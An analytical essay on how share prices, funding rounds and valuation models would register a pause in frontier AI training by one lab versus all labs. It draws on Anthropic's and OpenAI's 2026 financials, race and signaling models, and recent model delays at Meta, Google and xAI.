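# How investors would price a pause by one AI company and a pause by all of them

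## Pauses, AI company finances and how market reactions are measured

A pause in AI development is a deliberate, time-limited stop to some or all work on more capable models. If one leading AI company stops training new models for six months while its competitors carry on, investors may expect it to fall behind, and some will move their money to the competitors. If all the leading companies stop for the same six months, each keeps its place, and investors no longer have that reason to move their money. They would still have a reason to sell, because profits from better models would arrive later for every company. Whether a company loses less when everyone stops depends on what investors believe, and share prices and funding rounds offer some evidence of those beliefs.

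Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The two with the best-documented finances are Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A pause is unilateral when one lab pauses and its rivals carry on. An industry-wide pause covers all the leading labs at the same time, by agreement or by law. A conditional pause starts, or continues, only if rivals pause too.

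Anthropic's position is close to the conditional kind. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the registration statement that the company filed before it listed its shares in November 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators unilaterally, but would agree to the rest of what the companies call "pacing" (developing new capabilities more slowly without stopping) only if the whole industry did the same.

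### What can stop

"Pausing" can mean stopping any of several activities, and they affect revenue at very different speeds.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, mostly by predicting what comes next. A lab that stops pretraining can keep selling its existing models, but its revenue suffers later, when it has no next generation to sell.

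In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Labs can apply this to a model that has already finished pretraining, so many of the upgrades between model generations come from it. Customers would probably notice a pause in reinforcement learning sooner than a pause in pretraining.

Internal use means that a lab's own staff and software agents work with a new model before customers get it. It brings in no revenue, so stopping it would not affect the current quarter's sales. Investors might still care a good deal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models speed up AI research, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

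Public release is the activity closest to revenue. A lab that holds back a finished model has paid for it and cannot sell it, while its customers can go and buy a rival's newer one. They can do so quickly: much of Anthropic's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported. (Taking a model off sale is a more drastic step than any of these, and cuts revenue the same day.)

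Anthropic's revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half in the third quarter, helped by new models, price cuts and AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Price cuts and seasonal swings complicate the comparison, but it suggests that a company's position relative to its rivals can affect sales within a quarter.

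Revenue further in the future also matters, because it is most of what investors have paid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts that at 20.5 times the company's annualized revenue at the time. The data company PitchBook (2026) calculated that the price was justified only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. A pause in pretraining that costs nothing this year could still substantially reduce such a valuation.

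### How a frontier lab earns and spends money

AI labs sell subscriptions to individuals and charge businesses by the amount of text their models process. Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of it from enterprise customers paying for what they used, according to Kahn's account of the filing. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models.

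A pause in training probably would not save most of that $9.7 billion in the short run, because labs reserve computing capacity years ahead and owe much of the money whether they use the capacity or not. Anthropic's commitments stood at $895.4 billion in early November, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. A paused lab could turn idle training chips over to customers or let its short-term rentals lapse. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion of such rentals and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, as quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

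OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from documents reporters have seen and people they have spoken to. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives its third-quarter revenue and adjusted margin. The larger operating loss in the table includes pay in shares and comes from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes the best available number for computing, a projection that OpenAI prepared in July.

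| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | about 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | about $13.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Future computing and infrastructure | $895.4 billion committed, nearly all of it for computing | about $856 billion projected for 2026 to 2030 |

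The revenue row makes Anthropic look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI than it is. Anthropic's figure includes what customers pay for Claude through cloud companies, whereas OpenAI leaves out the partner's cut on some comparable sales. The bottom row compares signed contracts with a plan, over different periods, so it shows only that both companies are spending on the same enormous scale.

OpenAI has a weaker cash position than Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts OpenAI's cash outflow at $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic has since raised more by selling shares. If investors turned against both companies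 on the same day, OpenAI would come under financial strain first.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but its operating loss was $693 million. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge for the higher value of convertible notes, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If it converts into a fixed number of shares, its value rises with the share price, and the issuer may have to record the increase as an expense. Amazon's Anthropic notes convert into 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, valued these notes at $136.2 billion at $74 a share and $152.8 billion at $83, an increase of $16.6 billion. Such an expense takes no cash out of the company. Mowshowitz puts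 Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion.

The charge grows when investors become more optimistic. While such notes are outstanding, a pause that frightened investors would shrink the charge and make the reported result look better. Operating results and cash are therefore more useful than net loss for measuring the cost of a pause.

### Who funds the labs

Venture funds, which invest in young private companies, and sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states, buy shares in private funding rounds. They usually cannot sell quickly, so their leverage is to refuse the next round or insist on a lower price. OpenAI faced a mild form of this pressure in the autumn of 2026, when it scaled back a round to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and then gave investors more time to commit, according to Dina.

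The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, build data centers and rent out computing, and several also own part of the labs that rent from them. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Cape Fear Advisors estimates in *Anthropic, Adding It Up: The Judgment Calls* that close to half of that went to Microsoft, which is also a shareholder. Partners also finance much of OpenAI's building program, which Stan gives as the reason planned computing spending rose while projected cash burn fell. A cloud company that loses confidence can decline to build more capacity or ask for stricter payment terms. That could slow a lab more directly than a fall in its share price.

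Public shareholders who dislike a pause can sell on any trading day. Selling takes no cash out of the company, but a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. Outside shareholders in Anthropic can do little besides sell. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake generally elects the majority of the board.

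Lenders want interest and repayment, and they earn nothing extra if a lab does spectacularly well. When they worry about being repaid, they charge higher interest or refuse to lend. Dina notes that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which already makes its borrowing expensive. Both companies plan to borrow to pay for their growth.

### Measuring the effect of news

Shares move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with a given announcement. An event study tries to separate out the effect of one piece of news. It takes the share's actual return around the news and subtracts the return one would have expected from the movement of the whole market. The remainder is the abnormal return:

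abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market stands still. Researchers estimate both from the share's past returns, typically over several months before the event. Take an invented company with α = 0.1% and β = 1.5, which announces a pause on a day when the market falls 1% and its own shares fall 5%:

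- Expected return: 0.1% + 1.5 × (−1.0%) = −1.4%
- Actual return: −5.0%
- Abnormal return: −5.0% − (−1.4%) = −3.6%

A 3.6% fall in the share price of a company worth $1.4 trillion is a loss of about $50 billion in market value. It is less certain that the pause caused the fall. If the share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 4%, a 3.6% fall is within the normal range for a single day.

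Other news may also come out at the same time. For example, Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 contained the first full third-quarter results and the new total for computing commitments. In the same filing, Rijo reported, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If the shares had been trading that day, nobody could have said which of these disclosures moved the price.

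If news of a pause leaks, some of its effect reaches the price before the announcement. If investors already think a pause is 60% likely, the announcement moves the price by only the remaining 40% of the full effect, so a pause that takes 10% off a company's value looks like a 4% loss. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue leaked before the company filed it. Mowshowitz notes that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's value, marked Anthropic down only about 4% on the leak. He thinks this was because people already knew the company had been through a bad period.

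By early December 2026, Anthropic had traded for fewer than a dozen days, far too few to estimate its β, so an analyst has to borrow a value from similar companies. In the example above, a β of 1 would give an abnormal return of −4.1% and a β of 2 would give −3.1%. For a $1.4 trillion company, that difference is $14 billion, and it grows when the market moves more.

This method can understate the effect of an industry-wide pause because it subtracts market-wide movements, and AI suppliers and cloud companies make up a large part of the main American share indexes. Suppose that news of a pause by every lab pulls the market down 3%, and the invented company again falls 5%. Its expected return is now −4.4% and its abnormal return only −0.6%, though its shareholders have lost as much as before. Someone comparing the two abnormal returns would conclude that coordination had prevented most of the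 loss, but the calculation has only attributed that loss to the market. It helps to use an index without AI companies and to report the raw return next to the abnormal one.

None of this works for a company with no daily share price. A private company gets a new valuation when it sells new shares, at a price negotiated with a few investors. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in its March 2026 round and $1.25 trillion in the one it was still trying to close in December. Between rounds, employees and early investors sometimes sell existing shares, but these trades are sparse. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that such prices may rest on limited transactions and shouldn't be treated as fair value. If a private lab pauses between two rounds, investors' reaction to the pause therefore can't be measured separately, because the next round's price will also reflect every model release, price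 cut and shift in investor sentiment in the months between.

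## What one company's pause and an industry-wide pause do to a company's value

A short formula gives a rough idea of how much value a lab should lose by pausing alone, and how much less it might lose if every lab paused together:

V = B + s × F − K

V is the whole company's value to investors today. B is the value of its existing business of selling current models. F is today's value of all the industry's profits from future frontier models, before training costs. s is the share of those profits that investors expect the company to win, and K is what the company plans to spend on training.

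The amounts in this example are illustrative and in billions of dollars. Let B be 300, s 35%, F 2,000 and K 100. Then V = 300 + 700 − 100 = 900. This is about how much investors thought Anthropic was worth in May 2026. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* lists a funding round that valued the company at $900 billion before the $65 billion of new money and $965 billion after it. Nobody can observe s or F, though, and many other combinations would give the same total.

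Suppose the lab stops training for six months while its rivals keep training. Its expected share falls to 30%, and it saves 20 of its planned spending. F stays at 2,000 because the rivals release the next models on time. The lab is then worth 300 + 600 − 80 = 820, a fall of 8.9%.

If every lab stops for the same six months, this lab keeps its 35%, but the profits arrive half a year later, so investors value them less. At a discount rate of 12% a year, compounded continuously, the delay multiplies F by e^(−0.06), or 0.942, reducing it to about 1,884. The lab again saves 20, so it is worth 300 + 659 − 80 = 879, a fall of 2.3%.

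A joint pause might also give the labs less reason to cut prices, since none of them would be launching a better model. If that added 30 to the value of the existing business, the lab would be worth 909, slightly more than before the pause.

| Illustrative case | B | s | F | K | V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 300 | 35% | 2,000 | 100 | 900 | |
| This lab pauses alone | 300 | 30% | 2,000 | 80 | 820 | −8.9% |
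| All labs pause | 300 | 35% | 1,884 | 80 | 879 | −2.3% |
| All labs pause and prices hold up better | 330 | 35% | 1,884 | 80 | 909 | +1.0% |
| This lab pauses alone and saves nothing | 300 | 30% | 2,000 | 100 | 800 | −11.1% |
| All labs pause and save nothing | 300 | 35% | 1,884 | 100 | 859 | −4.5% |

### Losing share and losing time

In this example, each percentage point of share is worth 20, the same as the saving from a pause. A lab that pauses alone therefore avoids a net loss only if it loses no more than one point. Losing two points would take 40 off its value, about the same as the 41 in future profits it would lose in a joint pause. A joint pause reduces the loss only for a lab that would lose more than two points by pausing alone, and a lab with a comfortable lead might not lose that much.

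The effect of a joint pause on a lab's value depends heavily on the discount rate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between frontier labs and uses a rate of 3% a year. At that rate, a six-month delay costs the lab in the example only 10, less than it saves, so its value rises by 1.1%. At 20% its value falls by 5.2%, and at about 31% it falls by as much as if the lab had paused alone.

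Shareholders in a frontier lab probably want a return well above 3%. Broadcom's chip notes, a $42 billion borrowing arrangement that covers Anthropic's chip rent, carry 9% interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Lenders are normally repaid before shareholders, who take more risk and so expect a higher return.

The share a lab would lose by pausing for six months is harder to estimate. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to it by 2.5, so a six-month head start multiplies them by about 1.6. Gan assumes that this prize makes up half of the industry's eventual value and that the other half doesn't depend on who arrives first. If a lab starts with 35% of both halves, falling six months behind all its rivals would cut its share of the prize to about 26%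 and its overall share to about 30%.

That matches the illustrative figure but isn't independent evidence for it. Gan set the odds at the level that makes racing labs in the model devote half of their computing to research, rather than estimating them from market data.

A six-month pause may also put a lab less than six months behind. In Gan's model, a lab's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so research resumes at a faster pace than before. For a pause at the start of an 18-month race, the model's growth rates imply a final delay of about 2.4 months, and the same calculation then gives an overall share of 33%. But the lab has to keep paying for the additional chips, so it is unlikely to save the full 20. If it saved nothing, its value would fall by 4.4%.

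Apart from the effect of lost time, investors might mark down s if they take the pause as a sign that the lab's unreleased models are weak.

### Computing that the lab has to pay for anyway

The saving may be much smaller than 20, because a voluntary pause would not release Anthropic from its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic's total commitments had risen to $900.9 billion by November 10, with about half due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that over the life of the contracts Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel Microsoft capacity only if Microsoft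 breaks the contract or has not yet delivered that capacity.

If the lab in the example still had to pay the full 100, it would lose 11.1% by pausing alone and 4.5% in a joint pause. The gap between the two outcomes stays at 59 because the lab loses the same saving in both cases. Fixed commitments therefore make either kind of pause more expensive without changing how much a lab gains when its rivals pause too.

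Anthropic probably falls between the two assumptions. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in its third quarter, about half of the quarter's computing and infrastructure bill, which Sean puts at $9.9 billion. Letting rentals on that scale lapse for six months would save about $10 billion. The lab in the example would then lose 10.0% of its value if it paused alone and 3.4% in a joint pause. The assumed saving is somewhat too high, since some of the rented chips presumably serve customers.

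A paused lab could also use its idle training chips to sell more access to its existing models. Kahn reported that Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing, so this could be worth more than returning the chips if customers want more of the existing models. A lab pausing alone might find enough buyers at current prices, but if every lab did this at the same time, the large amount of added capacity could lower prices.

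For that reason, the 30 added for weaker price competition could easily be a loss instead. Subtracting 30 from the value of the existing business would leave the lab at 849, a fall of 5.6%. Gan's model does not include prices or customer demand, so it can't show which effect is stronger. An agreement that raised profits by softening price competition would also invite antitrust action, and Gan argues for keeping rules on the pace of research separate from agreements on prices or output.

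Any money the labs save by pausing is revenue their suppliers lose. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies total about $34 billion a year on average, and that revenue is fairly safe. Revenue from short-term rentals and from orders the labs have not yet signed is much less safe. If one lab pauses, its rivals may rent the capacity it gives up, but if they all pause, there are few other customers of that size. Chip shares fell in September 2026, when rival chief executives called for a joint slowdown.

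### Raising money after a pause

A fall in a lab's value could lead to further falls. The lab would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, or else raise less. If it raised less, it would buy less computing power, which would reduce its expected share of future profits and lower its value again.

This loop is weak in ordinary conditions. Suppose the lab in the example wants to raise 50. At a value of 900, the new investors get 50/950 of the company, or 5.3%. At 820, they get 50/870, or 5.7%, so the existing owners give up less than half a percentage point more.

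They might refuse to sell more than the original 5.3%. The lab would then raise 45.6 and have 4.4 less to spend on training. If each of those dollars would have brought in two dollars of future profits, the lab's value would fall by another 4.4, which would shrink the round by another 0.2, and so on. Together, these steps add less than 5 to the original loss of 80.

The loop is stronger if training is more productive. On average, the lab in the example earns 700 of future profits from 100 of training. If the dollars it cut were as productive as that average, the loop would turn a loss of 80 into a loss of 120. A sensible lab would cut its least promising work first, so using the average overstates the loss.

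The larger danger is that investors stop funding the lab altogether. A lab that needed 50 and got nothing would have to cut its remaining training budget from 80 to 30. If each dollar of training yields two dollars of future profit, the lab would save 50 on training but lose 100 in future profits. Its value would drop to 770, 14.4% below where it started. If its computing contracts prevented that cut, it would run short of cash.

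How likely this is depends on the lab's reserves. According to Sean, Anthropic had cash, short-term investments and unused credit equal to about 2.1 times its commitments for the following twelve months, before counting any money from its share sale. It could have waited out a closed market for some time. OpenAI has a weaker cash position and could not wait as long.

Funding terms can also cause sudden losses. Rijo reported from the exhibits to the filing that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a pause pushed revenue just below a target, Anthropic could lose a large sum at once, even if its share price had barely moved.

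The money that leaves a paused lab may go to its rivals. In the example, the five lost points of share are worth 100 to the other labs, which can then raise money on better terms. Some evidence suggests that investors compare the two largest labs this way, though it doesn't come from a pause. According to *Anthropic's rise is giving some OpenAI investors second thoughts*, OpenAI's existing shares traded at a discount in the spring of 2026, while demand for Anthropic's was very strong. Anthropic's annualized revenue had by then jumped from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. An investor who had backed both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI's latest round made sense only if the company would list at $1.2 trillion or more, which made Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion look like a bargain.

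OpenAI would feel such a shift in sentiment when it next sold new shares.

### The risk of disaster or harsh regulation

A pause may have a benefit that the formula leaves out. It could lower the chance that an AI disaster, or harsh regulation after an accident, destroys the lab's profits. Let R be the value of that reduction in risk:

V = B + s × F − K + R

Suppose investors think the lab's profits have a 90% chance of surviving, and B and F already reflect this. A joint pause pays for itself if R reaches 21, which requires the chance of survival to rise to about 92%. A lab pausing alone needs R to reach 80, which requires a 98% chance of survival.

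One lab's pause would also reduce the risk less, because its rivals would carry on. Gan calculated what happens when one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all three. The other two slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding everyone would achieve. If the same proportion held here, and a joint pause raised the chance of survival by two percentage points, one lab's pause would raise it by about half a point. That gain is worth about 5, compared with a loss of 80.

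Economists and philosophers have studied this problem as a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described teams that can finish first by skimping on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied similar reasoning to companies, which can protect their expected rank by investing less in safety. If they all do so, the risks could grow until even the winner barely benefits.

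Gan puts numbers on how reluctant a racing lab would be to slow down. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race. Under a common rule, the labs would accept one more month of delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A lab racing against two others would want a cut of 8.3 points:

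- It bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so the cut has to be three times as large before the month is worth it. This brings the requirement to 0.75 points.
- It would also be giving up part of its chance at the prize, which adds about 7.5 points.

The requirement is 5.0 points with two labs and 10.6 with four, because each lab then has more rivals who could take the prize. All these figures assume that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a 25% chance, a lab racing against two others would want a cut of 1.7 points, still about seven times what the labs would accept under a common rule. The exact multiples are a weak guide for investors who think the danger is much smaller.

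Labs might also hold back without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance when a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Both race when the danger is low, and self-interest alone rules out a permanent race when it is high. In between, either racing or holding back can sustain itself, so a lab's value would depend on which one investors expected.

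In the cautious pattern, the firm that is behind keeps racing, while the leader stops at a chosen point until its rival or safety research catches up. A leader could therefore pause alone for a while and lose only its lead. Fudenberg and Koh also show that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a realistic worry about frontier labs, which use new models internally before releasing them.

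A lab that has fallen behind might also take more risks when it restarts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. The participants were individuals playing a simplified game, so the result may not apply to companies. If it does, R would be smaller for a lab that pauses alone, and could be negative.

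### Investors who own several labs

Everything so far takes the view of someone who owns shares in one lab. An investor with shares in all of them would see the two kinds of pause very differently. Suppose the industry consists of three labs, and that each one saves 20 when it pauses. Leaving aside any change in prices or risk, the gains and losses in billions of dollars are:

| Investor's holding | One lab pauses | All labs pause |
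|---|---|---|
| 1% of the paused lab only | −0.80 | −0.21 |
| 1% of each lab | +0.20 | −0.56 |
| 1% of each lab and of all their suppliers | 0 | −1.16 |

When one lab pauses, an investor who owns 1% of each of the three labs loses on that holding and gains on the other two. The profits only move within the portfolio, and the paused lab saves some money. When all three pause, the whole industry's profits arrive later and no other holding offsets the loss. The bottom row is an extreme case because it treats all of the suppliers' lost sales as lost profit, when in practice the suppliers would also avoid some costs.

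So a coordinated pause protects an investor who owns a single lab, while an investor who owns shares in every lab would rather one lab paused alone. But the second investor also benefits from greater safety at every lab, and might gain overall from a joint pause if it lowered the risk enough.

Many of the labs' investors own stakes in more than one lab. At least 95 have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to a PitchBook tally in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia Capital and Altimeter Capital, two of the four funds that co-led Anthropic's round in May, are also OpenAI investors. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia own part of both labs and supply both, so they are closest to the bottom row of the table.

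However, few of these holdings are equal in size. The investment firm Iconiq Capital has put more than $1 billion into Anthropic and holds a smaller stake in OpenAI. If Anthropic alone paused, Iconiq would probably lose more on its Anthropic shares than it gained on its OpenAI shares.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, enmity measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. When two teams know nothing about each other's ability or their own, and skill can count for as much as cutting corners, the model gives a 50% chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 and no chance at 0.5. An investor with equal stakes in both teams has an enmity of 0 and would want neither of them to cut corners.

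Investors don't set the pace of research. At Anthropic, the founders and the trust hold most of the formal power. Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether shared ownership changes how fast companies innovate. Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2024), in *Innovation*, found that the effect depends on how the companies are related. When a company's innovation mainly takes customers from a rival, an investor who owns both gains little, but if the rival can also learn from the innovation, the investor gains through both companies.

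Antón and colleagues found that, across American public companies, greater common ownership was associated with less innovation for about half of the firms and more for the other half. Frontier labs sell similar products and use similar technology, so both effects apply to them. The study found no robust evidence that common ownership causes rivals to innovate less.

Research on venture capital is closer to the labs' situation, and less comforting for a lab that pauses alone. Taylor, Li and Liu (2023) studied drug startups that shared investors in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*. The investors held back projects and withheld funding at lagging startups, especially where research was expensive and the companies' technologies were similar. Frontier labs also do expensive research on similar technologies, although the sums are far larger and the labs have many more sources of money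 than a drug startup. An investor who owns stakes in several labs may hardly mind when one of them pauses, but may also see less reason to pay for it to catch up.

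## When investors read a delay as a sign of falling behind

Outsiders can't test a model that a lab has not released. When a lab stops work on a model and cites safety, investors have to guess whether the model was dangerous or just disappointing. A lab with a disappointing model would like investors to think it was dangerous, because that sounds better and is hard to disprove.

A pause is a signal, an action from which investors infer something they can't observe. It can change their estimate of the lab's value on the day of the announcement, before the lab has lost any time or customers.

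### How much a pause tells investors

Suppose investors are unsure how good the unreleased models are at the lab from the earlier example, which is worth $900 billion. They think there is a 70% chance that the lab is ahead of its rivals, which would make it worth $1,020 billion, and a 30% chance that it is behind and worth $620 billion. The weighted average is $900 billion.

Suppose investors also believe that labs pause 10% of the time when they are ahead and 40% of the time when they are behind, since trouble with a model is a common reason to stop. Out of 1,000 labs like this one, 700 are ahead, and 70 of those pause. The other 300 are behind, and 120 of those pause. Only 70 of the 190 labs that pause, or 36.8%, are therefore ahead. When this lab pauses, investors' estimate of its value falls to about 767, a drop of 14.7%.

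Investors might instead believe that labs pause mostly when they have a lead to spare. If labs that are ahead pause 30% of the time and labs that are behind pause 10% of the time, then 210 of the 240 labs that pause are ahead. The estimate rises to 970, a gain of 7.8%.

The odds that a lab is ahead start at 7 to 3. A pause multiplies them by the rate at which labs that are ahead pause, divided by the rate at which labs that are behind pause. Only this ratio matters, so if the two rates are equal, investors learn nothing from the pause about whether the lab is ahead.

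This change in beliefs is separate from the direct cost of lost share or lost time, which was 80 for a lab pausing alone and 21 in a joint pause. The table adds these amounts on the assumption that they are the same whether the lab is ahead or behind.

| What investors believe about pauses | Estimate after a pause | After the direct cost as well | Estimate if the lab carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
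| Labs that are behind pause more often (10% against 40%) | 767 (−14.7%) | 687 (−23.6%) | 931 (+3.5%) |
| Both kinds pause equally often | 900 | 820 (−8.9%) | 900 |
| Labs that are ahead pause more often (30% against 10%) | 970 (+7.8%) | 890 (−1.1%) | 878 (−2.5%) |
| Every lab has to pause | 900 | 879 (−2.3%) | |

When every lab has to pause, a pause carries no information about any one of them. For a lab that investors would otherwise suspect of weakness, this matters more than keeping its share of future profits: it avoids a loss of 133 from suspicion, compared with 59 from the difference in direct costs. But a lab whose pause investors would read as strength does slightly better by pausing alone, at 890 instead of 879. (A voluntary agreement would still carry some information, because investors could see which labs had been most eager to sign.)

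Even if a pause convinced every investor that the lab was ahead, the lab would gain only 120 in value from looking strong. For the gain to offset the pause's direct cost of 80, investors would need to be 90% sure that the lab was ahead, which requires labs that are ahead to pause nearly four times as often as labs that are behind.

A lab that investors wrongly suspect of weakness can recover the value it lost to that suspicion by releasing a strong model, but it may not win back the customers it lost in the meantime.

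### What makes a signal credible

The standard theory of signals comes from the economics of hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can identify able workers when they can't observe ability directly. In the simplest version, able workers produce 2 and the others produce 1. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit costs an able worker 0.5 and a less able worker 1.

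Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* therefore raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs a less able worker y* but an able worker only half of y*. Because of this difference, any y* between 1 and 2 makes studying worthwhile only for able workers, and employers are right to take education as a sign of ability.

A six-month pause is a poor signal of a lab's strength. If investors treated every pause as proof of strength, a lab that was behind could gain 400 in apparent value by pausing, at a direct cost of 80. It would pause too, and investors would soon stop believing the signal. For a pause to distinguish strong labs from weak ones, it would have to cost a weak lab more than 400 and a strong lab less than 400.

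Bluffing is less tempting because the gain lasts only until the lab has to release something. But a lab that sells new shares before then keeps the money, so investors have reason to look closely at a pause in the middle of a funding round, which is what OpenAI's investors faced in the autumn of 2026.

Withholding a finished model can be an even worse signal, because a lab with the best model available gives up immediate sales, while a lab with a mediocre one gives up very little. Stopping training is a somewhat better signal, at least for a lab with plenty of cash and a lead. Such a lab can fall back six months and still be level with its rivals, but a lab that is already behind and short of money may not get another funding round.

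*The Determination of Financial Structure* (Ross, 1977) applied similar reasoning to companies and their investors. Managers know more than the market does about their company's prospects, so investors can learn from how much they choose to borrow. In Ross's model, managers incur a personal penalty if the company goes bankrupt. Managers of a weak company could borrow as much as those of a strong one, but they would incur the penalty more often, so they borrow less. Investors are then right to put a higher value on the company with more debt.

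A lab's board could use the same idea without borrowing money by making executives forfeit part of their shares if the paused model failed an outside test of its capabilities after training resumed. Executives who knew the model was poor would be reluctant to accept those terms.

Autor (2016) explains in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, a lecture note on Spence's model, that signals can also cost more than they are worth to society. In the table's first row, the labs that carry on gain as much in total as the labs that pause lose, so the average estimate is still 900. If a pause only sorted labs into strong and weak, its direct cost would be a waste for the industry as a whole. But a pause that makes a disaster less likely has a benefit that education lacks in Spence's example.

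### Delays at Meta, Google and xAI

Several companies have delayed models because of weak performance or technical trouble, and two of them were publicly traded at the time. These cases give some idea of how investors react when they are fairly sure a delay has a bad cause.

Meta planned to launch its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025. It moved the launch to June and then to "fall or later", according to Nusca (2025) in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and Quartz reported that staff were debating whether it was enough of an advance to release. A year later, Bao noted in *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎* that Meta had never formally released it.

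Meta also delayed a second model, code-named Avocado, from March 2026 to at least May. Rajan, Nair and Paul reported for Reuters that its performance was between that of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. It was weak in reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests*, and Meta's leaders discussed licensing Gemini as a stopgap.

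Google then had a delay too. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in May 2026 that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June, but it was still not out by mid-July. Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* reported that an update to the model's training data had produced disappointing results and that the main problem was coding.

R&D World reported that Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, missed a planned launch of Grok 5 at the end of 2025. In March 2026, Musk acknowledged that Grok trailed its rivals in coding and that the company had not been built right the first time, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*.

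| Model | News of the delay | Launch date moved | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | May 15, 2025 | April to June, then fall or later | down more than 2% at the close |
| Avocado (Meta) | March 12, 2026 | March to at least May | down 3.3% the next day |
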